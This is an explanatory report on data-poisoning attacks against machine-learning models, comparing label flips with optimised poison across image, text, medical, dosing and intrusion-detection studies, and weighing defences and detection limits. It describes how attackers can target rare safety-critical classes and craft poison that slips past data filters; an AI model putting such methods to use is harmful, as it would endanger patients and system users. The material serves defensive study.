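An attacker who can write new training examples has far more options than one who can only flip labels. *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio et al., 2012) showed that an attacker can predict how a malicious example will change an SVM's boundary and adjust the example step by step to make the model worse. A few such examples significantly increased the error. But the experiments on handwritten digits used only 100 training images. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* later found that the attack weakened as the training set grew, even with the poisoned share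 fixed at 3%.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) asked in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* how much damage the worst possible attack could do when a developer removes outliers and then trains as usual. They calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage and built an attack that often came close to it. The defense worked well on two image datasets. But on IMDB film reviews, adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. That is a damage ratio of 3.7, compared with a maximum of 1 for an ideal learner facing added examples.

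Geometry explains some of the difference between datasets. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), a linear model is more vulnerable if the two classes lie close together and if the permitted poison can lie far out along the direction the model uses to separate them. The film reviews have both properties. For logistic regression, the attacks raised the error by about 2 percentage points on the most robust datasets and by 33 points on two versions of the Enron email collection, where the clean model's error was at most 2.5%.

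The same study gives direct evidence that distant examples cause much of the harm. With 10% poison, an attack on a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s raised the error by 7.7 points, but by only 1.0 point when the developer removed outliers first.

Text datasets are probably also vulnerable, because a few false examples can outweigh the little evidence a model has about a rare word. The dictionary attack on the spam filter worked for the same reason.

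### Attacks on neural networks that also change the images

Until recently, researchers found it hard to lower a neural network's overall accuracy by more than the share of training data they poisoned, which would be a damage ratio above 1. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty and presents an attack that did much better.

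The attack calculates how a small change to each pixel of each poisoned image would affect the finished model's error, by working backwards through the whole training process. It then changes the images in the direction that increases the error, trains a new model and repeats the calculation. The researchers let it alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. A single-layer network trained on the clean data reaches 83%, so the poison more than cancelled the advantage of using a deep network.

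These calculations don't work well with ordinary training, so Engstrom and colleagues adapted the training procedure to respond more smoothly to changes in the data. A real attacker couldn't ask a developer to do that, so the researchers also used the same poisoned images in a standard training run. Accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

The table compares this with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. The networks and training procedures differ, so small differences in the ratio don't matter.

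| Attack | Share poisoned | Points lost | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label swaps (2022) | 3% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Altered images with correct labels (2022) | 3% | 5.54 | 1.8 |
| Gradient Canceling, impossible pixel values allowed (2023) | 3% | 13.73 | 4.6 |
| Gradient Canceling, valid pixel values only, as retested in 2025 | 2.5% | under 1 | under 0.4 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, standard training | 2.5% | 10.2 | 4.1 |
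| Engstrom and colleagues, adapted training | 2.5% | 14.4 | 5.8 |

Gradient Canceling, from Lu, Kamath and Yu's *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), owed much of its strength to pixel values that no real image could have, such as a point brighter than white. When Lu and colleagues restricted their poison to the normal range on MNIST, the damage at 3% poison fell from 22.8 points to 11.3 for logistic regression. In the later test on CIFAR-10, the damage almost disappeared. The absurd measurement in the least-squares example has the same weakness, and the same check removes both.

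Engstrom and colleagues' result is the most worrying one in the table because they kept to valid pixel values. But their attack optimised images and labels together, so it doesn't show how much damage wrong labels do alone. The labels could be mixtures, such as partly "cat" and partly "truck", which a crowd worker usually can't enter. The attacker also needed the training data and detailed knowledge of the network and how its developers train it. Each round of the attack takes more computation than training the model once.

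An attacker who can watch the training can do even more damage. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Naturally Makes Data Poisons* (Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), the attacker saw the model's current parameters at every step and could add new poison each time. This reduced neural networks on CIFAR-10 to the accuracy of random guessing, even though the attacker never saw the honest training data. Someone who poisons a dataset once and then waits doesn't have this opportunity, though a participant in a shared training project comes closer to having it.

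### A threshold for reaching a chosen faulty model

Lu and colleagues also tried to explain why small amounts of poison so often fail. Like Suya and colleagues, they considered an attacker who first chooses a faulty model and then looks for data that will make training produce it. For many types of model, no such data exists if the attacker can add only a small amount.

Each training example pulls the model's parameters in some direction, and training can settle only where all the pulls cancel out. A faulty model gets many clean examples wrong, and those examples pull its parameters towards zero. To keep the model faulty, the poisoned examples have to pull the parameters away from zero just as hard.

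In logistic regression, there is a limit to how hard one example can push outwards. It pushes outwards only if the faulty model predicts its label, and otherwise it pulls inwards. But the more confident the model already is in that label, the less training increases its confidence. If $t$ measures how far the example lies on the side of the faulty model's boundary that matches its label, the outward push is $t/(1+e^{t})$. This is zero on the boundary, reaches its maximum of about 0.28 at a moderate distance, and then falls towards zero.

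Let $\theta^{*}$ be the faulty model's parameters and $g$ the average gradient of its loss on the clean data. The smallest number of poisoned examples that can produce this model, as a share of the clean ones, is then

$$r_{\min}=\max\left\{\frac{\langle \theta^{*},\,g\rangle}{0.28},\;0\right\}$$

where $\langle \theta^{*},g\rangle$ is the strength of the clean data's inward pull. If that pull is 0.028, the attacker has to add at least 10% as many examples as the clean set contains. If it is 0.28, the attacker needs as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because its examples can push in any direction with unlimited force. A single extreme one can be enough, as it was in the example above.

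In a small artificial problem, Lu and colleagues chose target models that got every case wrong. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to zero only when the budget was above the threshold. On standard image collections, they chose target models that were 20 to 71 points less accurate than the clean ones. The estimated thresholds were between about 1 and 2.5, so reproducing one of these models would take at least roughly as much poison as clean data.

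This helps to explain why attackers with 3% of the data rarely ruin a model completely, but it doesn't guarantee that they do little harm. The threshold applies to one chosen model, and an attacker with too little poison to produce that model may still produce another bad one. With 3% poison, far below any of these thresholds, Lu and colleagues still reduced accuracy by 6 to 23 points. The figures above for neural networks and problems with many classes are estimates, and the limits that Lu and colleagues proved for those cases are several times lower.

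The experiments changed inputs and kept the labels, but for logistic regression the threshold covers any data the attacker might add, including unaltered inputs with false labels. An attacker who can only mislabel has fewer options, so the threshold for that attacker is at least as high. The formula doesn't cover flipping existing labels, which also reduces the clean data's influence.

### Comparing untargeted and targeted flips

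Few experiments test both goals in the same system. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025) did so in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, using a form of federated learning where each participant runs the first layers of a neural network on its own data and a central server runs the rest. They divided MNIST among ten participants, and recordings of five types of heartbeat among five participants.

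In the untargeted attack, dishonest participants replaced all their labels with a single class. In the targeted attack, they relabelled only the examples of one class as another. The researchers tried two ways of dividing the network between the participants and the server. The table shows accuracy when 40% of the participants were dishonest.

| Data | No attack | Untargeted flips | Targeted flips |
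|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first division | 96.46% | 89.86% | 91.35% |
| Digits, second division | 96.54% | 86.06% | 90.58% |
| Heartbeats, first division | 88.87% | 33.87% | 83.19% |
| Heartbeats, second division | 88.89% | 26.50% | 82.62% |

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla conclude that the system is more vulnerable to untargeted attacks, but the untargeted attackers changed far more labels. On the digits, they falsified about 36% of all the training labels, since a tenth of their labels already belonged to the chosen class, while the targeted attackers falsified about 4%. The damage ratios were therefore about 0.2 and 0.3 for the untargeted flips and about 1.3 and 1.5 for the targeted ones, which means the targeted attack lowered overall accuracy several times as much per label changed.

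The heartbeat data probably show the opposite pattern. If the five heartbeat types were equally common, the untargeted ratios would be about 1.7 and 2, and the targeted ratios about 0.7 and 0.8. These figures are rough because the true proportions may be quite different.

The loss in the heartbeat result is surprisingly large. Three honest participants outnumbered two dishonest ones, so a learner that used the most common label for each type of beat should have lost nothing, but the network lost at least 55 points. With one dishonest participant out of five, the loss was 2 points with the first division of the network and 14 with the second. Damage in such a system can evidently rise suddenly, and a test with a small poisoning budget may not reveal this.

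### Whether flipping labels is enough

NIST notes that an attacker may have to flip a large percentage of the labels to degrade a model, which is true of random flips. When an attacker falsified a fifth of the labels in MNIST, logistic regression lost 7 points of accuracy and the random forest barely changed. Simple swaps of 3% of the labels had little effect on deep networks.

The remark is less reliable when the attacker chooses which labels to flip. Xiao and colleagues showed that well-chosen flips can do many times as much damage as random ones, particularly to a flexible model with few training examples. Small training sets are common in specialised fields where labels are expensive. But even under these conditions, the attackers mostly had to flip 10% or 20% of the labels to do great damage.

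In the experiments where poisoning a small share of the training data had a large effect, the attackers did more than flip labels. They wrote emails that contained a whole dictionary, invented film reviews, or optimised images pixel by pixel. Linear text models are the most vulnerable, and neural networks are vulnerable to attackers who know a great deal about how their developers train them. None of these experiments optimised the labels alone against a large neural network, so they don't show whether such an attack would work much better than simple label swaps.

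The skin-lesion example at the start assumed that flipping 2% of the labels would lower accuracy from 90% to 87%, which is a damage ratio of 1.5. That loss now looks too high for flips spread at random over 10,000 images, and a loss of less than one point is more likely. An attacker who chose the flips carefully might cause a three-point loss, but would probably need access to the hospitals' data and a good idea of how they train the model.

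## Why a few wrong labels can do great harm in medicine and other high-stakes uses

Accuracy counts every error equally, but for a hospital that uses a model to find cancers, a missed tumour is much worse than a false alarm. A small fall in accuracy can therefore hide a lot of harm, and some attacks do harm even as accuracy rises.

A few wrong labels can matter more in high-stakes uses for four reasons. The important cases are often rare, so a model learns about them largely from a small number of labels. Users often act only when an estimated risk passes a threshold, so a change in the estimates can reverse many decisions at once. Missing a case usually does more harm than a false alarm. And one model may be used to make decisions about a very large number of people.

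### A screening model that misses more cases as its accuracy rises

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital trains a model on 100,000 past records, 1,000 of them positive, meaning the patient had the disease. The base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the class of interest, is 1%. The model estimates each new patient's risk, and the hospital refers patients for further tests if their estimated risk is at least 10%.

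An attacker picks 500 of the positive records at random and relabels them negative. This changes 0.5% of all the labels but half of the positive ones. In any group of similar patients, the data now contain half as many positive cases as before, so a model that has learned these proportions estimates half the risk. A patient whose true risk is 15% gets an estimate of 7.5% and goes home. Under the same rule, the hospital now refers only patients whose true risk is at least 20%.

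Suppose the hospital then screens 100,000 new patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease. The clean model would have caught 800 of them, including 400 with a risk between 10% and 20%. If the average risk in that band is 15%, the band contains 400/0.15, or about 2,670 patients, of whom about 2,270 don't have the disease and would be false alarms. The poisoned model refers nobody in the band. It misses 400 more cases but raises about 2,270 fewer false alarms, so it makes about 1,870 fewer errors. Accuracy rises by about 1.9 percentage points, while sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model catches, falls from 80% to 40%.

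The damage ratio, which measures lost accuracy, is about −3.7 here, so by that measure the attack improved the model. This can happen because a model that never refers anyone is 99% accurate when the base rate is 1%.

The base rate matters because it determines how much of the positive class the attacker can reach. If the attacker spends a budget $\eta$ entirely on positive labels and the base rate is $\pi$, a share $\eta/\pi$ of the positive labels disappears. A rule that refers patients at an estimated risk of $t$ then refers them only at a true risk of

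$$\frac{t}{1-\eta/\pi}$$

The table applies this to a threshold of 10% and a budget of 0.5%.

| Base rate | Share of positive labels flipped | True risk at which the hospital now refers patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6% | 83% | 60% |

The same number of flips hardly affects a model for a common condition and nearly disables one for a rare condition.

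A threshold of 10% also implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because referring a patient with a 10% risk then does as much harm on average as sending them home. By that standard, the poisoned model's 400 additional missed cases are as bad as 3,600 false alarms, and it prevents only 2,270. The hospital would consider it clearly worse, even though it is more accurate.

An attacker who wanted to lower accuracy would never choose these flips. Theorists who define degradation as causing as many errors as possible may therefore misjudge what a saboteur would do, unless they give missed cases more weight.

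The attack also depends on how the hospital uses the estimates. Halving all of them leaves the patients in the same order, so a hospital that always refers the 4,000 patients with the highest estimates would refer much the same people as before. (The estimates would be somewhat less reliable, since the model has fewer positive examples to learn from.)

Some developers would escape this attack by accident because they balance their training data. Ramachandra and Vaithiyanathan (2026), in *BCFL-DAI-PUB*, trained a shared credit model on 307,511 loan records, of which 8.1% were defaults, and added examples of defaults until they made up half of the data. With a cut-off of 50%, a model trained on balanced data flags every borrower whose risk is above the default rate in the original data. If an attacker flips half of the default labels at random before the data is balanced, both the risks and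 the default rate halve, so the model flags the same borrowers. Balancing wouldn't help if the attacker concentrated the flips on one kind of borrower.

### One model for many patients

The 400 additional missed cases come from one hospital's patients. If ten hospitals of the same size used the model, it would miss 4,000 additional cases in total, and the attacker would still have changed only 500 labels.

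If two hospitals use the same poisoned model, it can miss the same type of tumour at both, so a patient gains little by going to the second for another opinion. A radiologist who overlooks that type of tumour endangers only their own patients, and a colleague may notice the mistake. A chatbot that has learned medical falsehoods from its training text can similarly repeat them to many users.

### A class too small to affect accuracy

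In the skin-lesion example, accuracy could fall by no more than the targeted group's share of the cases. To derive that limit for any class, let $\beta$ be the class's share of the test cases, $a$ the share of them that the model gets right, and $b$ the share of all other cases that it gets right. Overall accuracy is then

$$\beta a+(1-\beta)b$$

If an attack lowers $a$ to $a'$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, accuracy falls by $\beta(a-a')$, which can never be more than $\beta$.

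This bound, from *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), holds only if the other classes stay unaffected, although the paper presents it as valid for any model and any attack. That condition isn't guaranteed. In the earlier experiments on poisoning one group of photographs, accuracy also fell outside the group. It can rise there too, as in the screening example when the false alarms disappear.

Dahme tested such an attack on a neural network that identifies vehicles by their sound. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings from intersections in Melbourne, of which 84.4% were of cars and 2.7% were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which is 0.5% of the whole dataset but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. The trained model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6% before and after the attack. A traffic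 authority that used this model to keep heavy vehicles off a weak bridge would have missed almost all trucks.

This effect is surprisingly strong, since about three quarters of the training trucks still had the right label. Before the flips, a model that predicts the most common label among similar clips would call a sound a truck if more than half of those clips were trucks. After the flips, more than about 68% of them would have to be trucks, so the flips should affect only trucks that sound a good deal like cars.

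It is also unclear why accuracy didn't change. According to Dahme, the clean model misclassified almost no trucks as cars. If it recognised nearly all of them, misclassifying 95.7% of trucks after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, since trucks make up 2.7% of the data. The clean model may already have confused many trucks with other vehicles, or it may have mistaken many cars for trucks and stopped doing so after the attack. Dahme gives no breakdown that would show which. The clean model was also only 3.2 points more accurate than one that labels every vehicle a car. And in the largest version of the attack, Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks, which is more than the training set contained. The 95.7% figure should therefore be treated with some caution, but the bound doesn't depend on it.

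Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a small white square to the images of sound that the network receives. The model was supposed to misclassify trucks only when the square was present, but it classified 94.87% of them as cars with or without it. The false labels had already caused a general failure to recognise trucks, so an attacker would not have had the precise control that the backdoor was meant to provide.

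The main attack is targeted manipulation, because it aims to make the model give one wrong answer for one class. But a saboteur who doesn't care about trucks and only wants to cause harm may also have good reason to use it. Attacking a rare class that matters for safety takes few wrong labels, and the saboteur doesn't have to know who the victims will be.

Some classes are so rare that an attacker would need to change only a few labels. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, 2026) trained intrusion detectors on 683,167 network traffic records, of which only 7 were examples of Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory. Relabelling four of those seven, or 0.0006% of the training records, would leave most of the Heartbleed examples mislabelled. The test set contains only two Heartbleed examples,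 so missing both would lower accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

### Wrong doses of a blood thinner

When a model predicts a number instead of a class, a false label can be wrong by a large amount. The best-known example is predicting the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause serious bleeding.

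Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attacked linear models that predict a patient's weekly dose of a drug from details such as age, genes and other medicines. Their stated goal was to degrade the models, so they added made-up patients, choosing both details and doses to make the predictions as bad as possible while staying within the range of values in the real data.

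The table shows how much the predicted doses changed when the attacker's records made up 20% of the training data. LASSO and ridge regression are two common types of linear model.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) | Dose changed by at least (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

A 139% increase would raise the median dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. With 8% of the training data poisoned, half of the patients' doses still changed by about 75% or more. These errors are very large, but 8% and 20% are not small shares of the data. The attacks worked less well on a model that predicted interest rates for loans. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this was because a linear model fitted the loan data poorly even without poisoning.

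Two years later, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, used a much smaller budget on the same problem. The 59 contributors to the warfarin data each supplied 1.7% of the records on average, so the researchers set the attacker's budget at 2%. The attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a separate sample of similar patients. The attacker picked patients whose doses were close to one end of the permitted range and changed each dose to the opposite end, leaving the patients' other details the same.

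Müller and colleagues counted a predicted dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the right one. Across seven types of model, the number of acceptable doses fell by a median of 21%. The average error rose from about 8.5 to 11.1 mg a week. One dishonest contributor with a typical share of the data could therefore have done noticeable damage without any special knowledge.

Huber regression, which penalises large errors less severely than the squared loss used by most of the other models, hardly changed. Its average error rose from 8.40 to 8.46 mg, and the share of its doses that were acceptable rose slightly. An improved version of TRIM, the defence that discards the examples with the highest loss, also brought the median error of the seven models back to 8.51 mg. A developer who plans ahead can thus prevent most of this damage by choosing a suitable training method.

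### Flipped labels in intrusion detection

Security researchers often test label flipping on intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic as normal or as an attack. Attackers would benefit if a detector accepted their traffic as normal.

In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) flipped labels from "attack" to "normal" in the training data of a very small model designed for a quantum computer. The model had 24 adjustable parameters, and 57% of its 2,000 training and validation records were attacks.

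| Attack labels flipped | Share of all labels | Sensitivity | Normal traffic flagged as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 100% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 15% | 8.5% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

The two smaller poisoning budgets caused no missed attacks, but the largest made the detector miss 38.7% of them. False alarms fell at all three budgets, as they do in the screening example, because the model became more likely to answer "normal". But attacks weren't rare in these data, so missing them visibly lowered accuracy, which averaged 76.4% at the largest budget, compared with 92.2% for the clean version that Ajmal and colleagues selected. A developer who had tested only the two smaller budgets would have concluded that the detector was safe.

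*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a lower base rate, in which attacks made up roughly 20% of the traffic. Three organisations each trained 100 decision trees, and the shared detector took a majority vote among all 300. One organisation flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of its own labels at random. The shared detector's accuracy never fell by more than 0.02 points, because the other two organisations' 200 trees outvoted the 100 trained on flipped labels. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are genuine, never fell below 0.9995. A score that high is possible only if the detector catches about 99.9% of attacks, so the flips had no important effect.

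Voting explains much of this result, and a system that averages participants' updates has less protection. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection* reports severe damage to such a system when 20% of participants flip their labels, and worse damage at 30%.

Some detectors learn only from traffic labelled normal and flag anything that looks different. In *Robust IoT security using isolation forest and one class SVM algorithms*, Zahoor, Abbasi and colleagues (2025) tested two of these on traffic from internet-connected devices, where 36% of the traffic was attacks. The better one caught practically every attack when trained on clean data. Relabelling 30% of the attacks as normal significantly reduced performance. Each false label puts an attack among the detector's examples of normal traffic, and the training data contains no correctly labelled attacks to offset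 it. This was a large amount of poison, though, since about one in seven of the records labelled normal would have been an attack.

*FortiNIDS* relabels 30% of normal traffic in one attack and up to 90% of the poisoned examples in another, and acknowledges that these levels may be higher than in practice. Such results are useful for testing defences, but they don't support the claim that a few wrong labels are enough to do great harm.

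### Flipped labels in diagnosis

Random mislabelling has often done little harm to diagnostic models. *CanID* describes a program that identifies childhood cancers from the activity of a tumour's genes. Its developers shuffled between 5% and 50% of the training labels, ten times at each level. Accuracy declined as they shuffled more labels, but stayed within 5% of the original over at least part of that range.

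Even random labelling errors can mainly harm the detection of one disease. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* tested programs that identify a virus from fragments of its genome. Random mislabelling hardly affected one of them, and a random forest's answers began to change only when about 75% of the labels were wrong. But a neural network stopped identifying SARS when far fewer labels were wrong. An average over all the viruses would have shown little sign of this failure.

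The experiments with diagnostic and intrusion-detection models therefore only partly support the screening example. Flipping labels from positive to negative made a detector miss more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. But most of the models withstood a small share of random flips, and large effects usually required flipping at least 8% of the labels. The exception is Dahme's truck classifier, where the important class was so small that 48 labels made up a quarter of it. A budget below 1% becomes dangerous when the attacker concentrates on a rare class.

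### Which errors a person would catch

A model's mistake harms someone only if nobody corrects it in time, and none of these experiments tracked whether that happened. The success rates that Abtahi and colleagues collected for attacks on medical AI also come from laboratory studies, some of which used ordinary photographs.

People usually check false alarms. A healthy patient referred by mistake has more tests, which find nothing wrong, and a security analyst who investigates a false alert finds harmless traffic. Missed cases usually get no such follow-up, because the sick patient goes home reassured and the intruder's traffic passes as normal. An attacker who relabels positive training examples as negative makes the model miss more of these cases.

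Whether a doctor catches the cases that the model misses depends on which patients the doctor sees. In the screening example, a doctor who examines only the patients that the model refers would catch none of the 400 additional missed cases. Suppose instead that a doctor reads every scan without knowing the model's answer, and the hospital refers a patient if either the doctor or the model flags the scan. If the doctor alone catches 80% of cases and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's, they would together miss 40 of the 1,000 cases with the clean model and 120 with the poisoned one. The attack would then cause 80 additional missed cases instead of 400.

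That is probably too optimistic, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for a doctor too. A doctor who sees a low risk score before looking at the scan may also look less carefully. A second reader who relies on the same model adds much less protection.

Clinicians have a better chance of catching a wrong dose of warfarin. A doctor or pharmacist would probably question a weekly dose that had more than doubled. The smaller errors in the study by Müller and colleagues would be harder to spot, but doctors regularly test how quickly a warfarin patient's blood clots and adjust the dose. A wrong prediction could still harm someone in the first days of treatment. The error might last much longer with a drug whose effects no quick test can measure.

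Reviewers who check training labels can also miss an attack, because the false labels may look like honest mistakes. Many chest X-ray collections get their labels from software that reads the radiologist's report, and some mark a disease as absent when the report doesn't mention it. To imitate the errors in such data, *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* flips positive labels to negative at four times the rate that it flips negative labels to positive. An attacker who labels positive cases as negative would therefore produce the kind of error that reviewers already expect. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found that flipped labels were harder to tell from correct ones in chest X-rays than in handwritten digits.

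An applicant whom a lending model wrongly approves won't appeal, so the lender finds out about the mistake months later, when the borrower stops paying, and may blame the economy. The default still adds a correct label to the lender's records. A wrongly refused applicant can appeal, but if they don't, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid, so later training data contain nothing to correct the mistake.

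## Whether degradation is noticed, and which defences answer which goal

According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers can usually detect an attack aimed at general degradation by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy and recall, because the attack makes them much worse. They add that preventing such an attack during training is better than discovering it when testing or using the model.

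Users can notice denial of service without statistics, for example when a spam filter blocks a third of their legitimate mail. They are much less certain to notice slow sabotage, because a drop of one or two points can be smaller than the chance variation in test scores.

### How small a loss a test can detect

If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and its developer tests it on $n$ cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

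$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

When a model with 90% accuracy is tested on 1,000 cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.95 percentage points. Roughly one test in twenty will be off by more than 1.9 points by chance.

Suppose a hospital tests last year's model on one sample of patients and this year's model on another. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from $a_1$ to $a_2$, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of cases it needs in each sample is about

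$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)\big]}{(a_1-a_2)^2}$$

For a fall from 90% to 89%, that is about 15,000.

| Fall from 90% | Cases needed in each sample | Chance of detection with 1,000 in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,700 | 11% |
| 2 points | 3,800 | 30% |
| 3 points | 1,800 | 56% |
| 5 points | 700 | 92% |
| 10 points | 200 | nearly 100% |

The hospital can do better by running the new model and last year's model on the same patients, because only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong affect the comparison. If the new model gets 2% of cases wrong that the old one got right, and 1% right that the old one got wrong, about 2,300 cases are enough to detect the one-point fall in accuracy. But last year's model may have learned from poisoned data too. Even if it didn't, the two models may differ for reasons other than poisoning, such as a new camera.

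Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. In the earlier screening example, flipped labels raised accuracy while sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%. The hospital could detect a fall that large with twenty or thirty sick patients in each sample. But at a base rate of 1%, finding that many would mean following up 2,000 to 3,000 people per sample, including everyone the model had classified as healthy.

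### Test labels from the same poisoned source

Developers often take their test set from the same collection as their training data. If an attacker has flipped labels throughout the collection, some of the test labels are false too. With two possible labels and a share $\rho$ of them flipped at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ appears to have an accuracy of

$$a(1-\rho)+(1-a)\rho$$

A model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 93.2% when 2% of the test labels are wrong. Those wrong labels account for all 1.8 missing points. If poisoning has also reduced the model's true accuracy to 94%, the score is 92.2%, and the developer can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the model and how much from the test labels.

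Random label flips hardly affect a comparison of two models on the same test set, since a true difference of 1 point still appears as 0.96 points. But they spoil comparisons with an earlier score on cleaner labels or with a fixed standard the model must meet.

Label flips that follow a pattern can make a poisoned model score higher than a clean one. In the skin-lesion example, false training labels on pale melanomas lowered true accuracy from 90% to 88%. Suppose the attacker also relabelled 20 of the 30 pale melanomas in the test set as benign, at random. The clean model catches 24 of the 30, but on average its answers would match only 12 of their labels. The poisoned model catches 4, and its answers would match about 19. The clean model would score 88.8% and the poisoned one 89.5%, so a developer choosing between them would pick the poisoned one.

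A hospital could avoid this by getting its test labels from a separate, trusted source, such as new biopsies. But biopsies are expensive, and a test set small enough to check thoroughly may be too small to reveal a one-point loss.

### Malice or carelessness

A developer who finds that 2% of the labels are wrong has little reason to suspect an attack, because random flips at that rate look just like ordinary annotation errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that an average of about 3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, including about 6% in the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

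A pattern in the errors is more suspicious, but honest mistakes can have patterns too. An annotator who doesn't know that a melanoma can lack pigment will label pale melanomas benign, as the attacker in the example does. Records of who supplied each label can link the errors to one person but may not show whether that person meant harm.

The developer can correct the labels without knowing the motive. The motive matters afterwards, because an attacker, unlike a careless annotator, may study the developer's checks and find a way around them.

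### Common defences and their limits

Vassilev and colleagues list separate defences for the two goals, but several of them offer some protection against both.

| Defence | How it works | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Removing outliers | Discard examples that look unlike others with the same label | Degradation through extreme examples |
| Rejecting data that lower accuracy | Train with and without an example, and discard it if accuracy falls | Degradation through a few very harmful examples |
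| Trimmed loss | Train a model, discard the examples it fits worst, and repeat | Degradation through a minority of bad examples |
| Relabelling by neighbours | Change a label that most similar examples contradict | Scattered label flips |
| Partitioning and voting | Train many models on separate parts of the data and take a vote | Either goal, with a small poisoning budget |
| Differential privacy | Add noise during training so that no single example has much influence | Either goal, with a handful of poisoned examples |

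In the 2008 spam study, rejecting training emails that lowered accuracy worked against the dictionary emails, but only because each one did noticeable damage. This defence should miss ordinary label flips. If 200 flips together lower a model's accuracy by one percentage point, each lowers it by about 0.005 points, while the smallest measurable change on 1,000 test cases is 0.1 points.

Relabelling by neighbours fails when most nearby labels are false. Two thirds of the pale melanomas in the example have false labels, so if a pale melanoma's closest neighbours are mostly other pale melanomas, most of those neighbours are labelled benign. The procedure would then keep most of the false labels and change most of the remaining true ones. Trimmed losses have the same weakness, as the earlier attacks on groups showed.

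Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the model. In its strictest form, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a setting that the developer chooses. Changing $k$ examples can multiply it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and training on clean data produces a model that misclassifies a certain lesion 2% of the time, five poisoned examples can raise this to 3.3% at most. With 200 poisoned examples, the factor is almost 500 million, so the guarantee no longer provides a useful limit. The noise added during training can also make the model less accurate, so a hospital that uses this defence might lose some accuracy even if nobody poisons its data.

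### Attacks that get past data filters

Filters work well against attackers who haven't planned for them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that common filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried, and then designed new attacks that got past those filters.

They tested five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of examples in each class. One removed examples that were far from their nearest neighbours. The attackers beat it by putting many poisoned examples in almost the same place, so that each had close neighbours. Another removed examples too far from the average of their class, so the attackers looked for the most damaging positions within the permitted distance.

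Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever filter the defender used. Each percentage point of poison therefore added an average of about 7 percentage points of error on Enron and 5.7 on IMDB. An attack of this type had almost no effect on handwritten 1s and 7s.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and a person might have noticed that some of their examples were odd. The results also date from 2018 and concern linear models. But Koh and colleagues identified a more general weakness in outlier detectors, which are suited to errors that arise independently and can miss poisoned examples that an attacker has coordinated to make one another look normal.

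Poison that is hard to find in the data can still have an obvious effect on the model, as it did in these attacks. A spam filter whose error rate rises from 3% to 24% would fail any ordinary test on clean mail.

### A guarantee from voting

Training a separate model on each part of the data and having the models vote can guarantee that a prediction won't change, whatever the attacker's strategy. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns examples to parts without using their labels, so flipping one label can affect only one model.

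Suppose a hospital splits its 10,000 skin-lesion images into 100 parts of 100, and treats a tied vote as "malignant". For one patient, 80 models vote "malignant" and 20 vote "benign". In the worst case, each flipped label turns one "malignant" vote into a "benign" one and narrows the gap by two. After 30 flips the vote is 50 to 50, and the answer is still "malignant". Only the 31st flip can change it. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the number of flips that the prediction is certain to survive is

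$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

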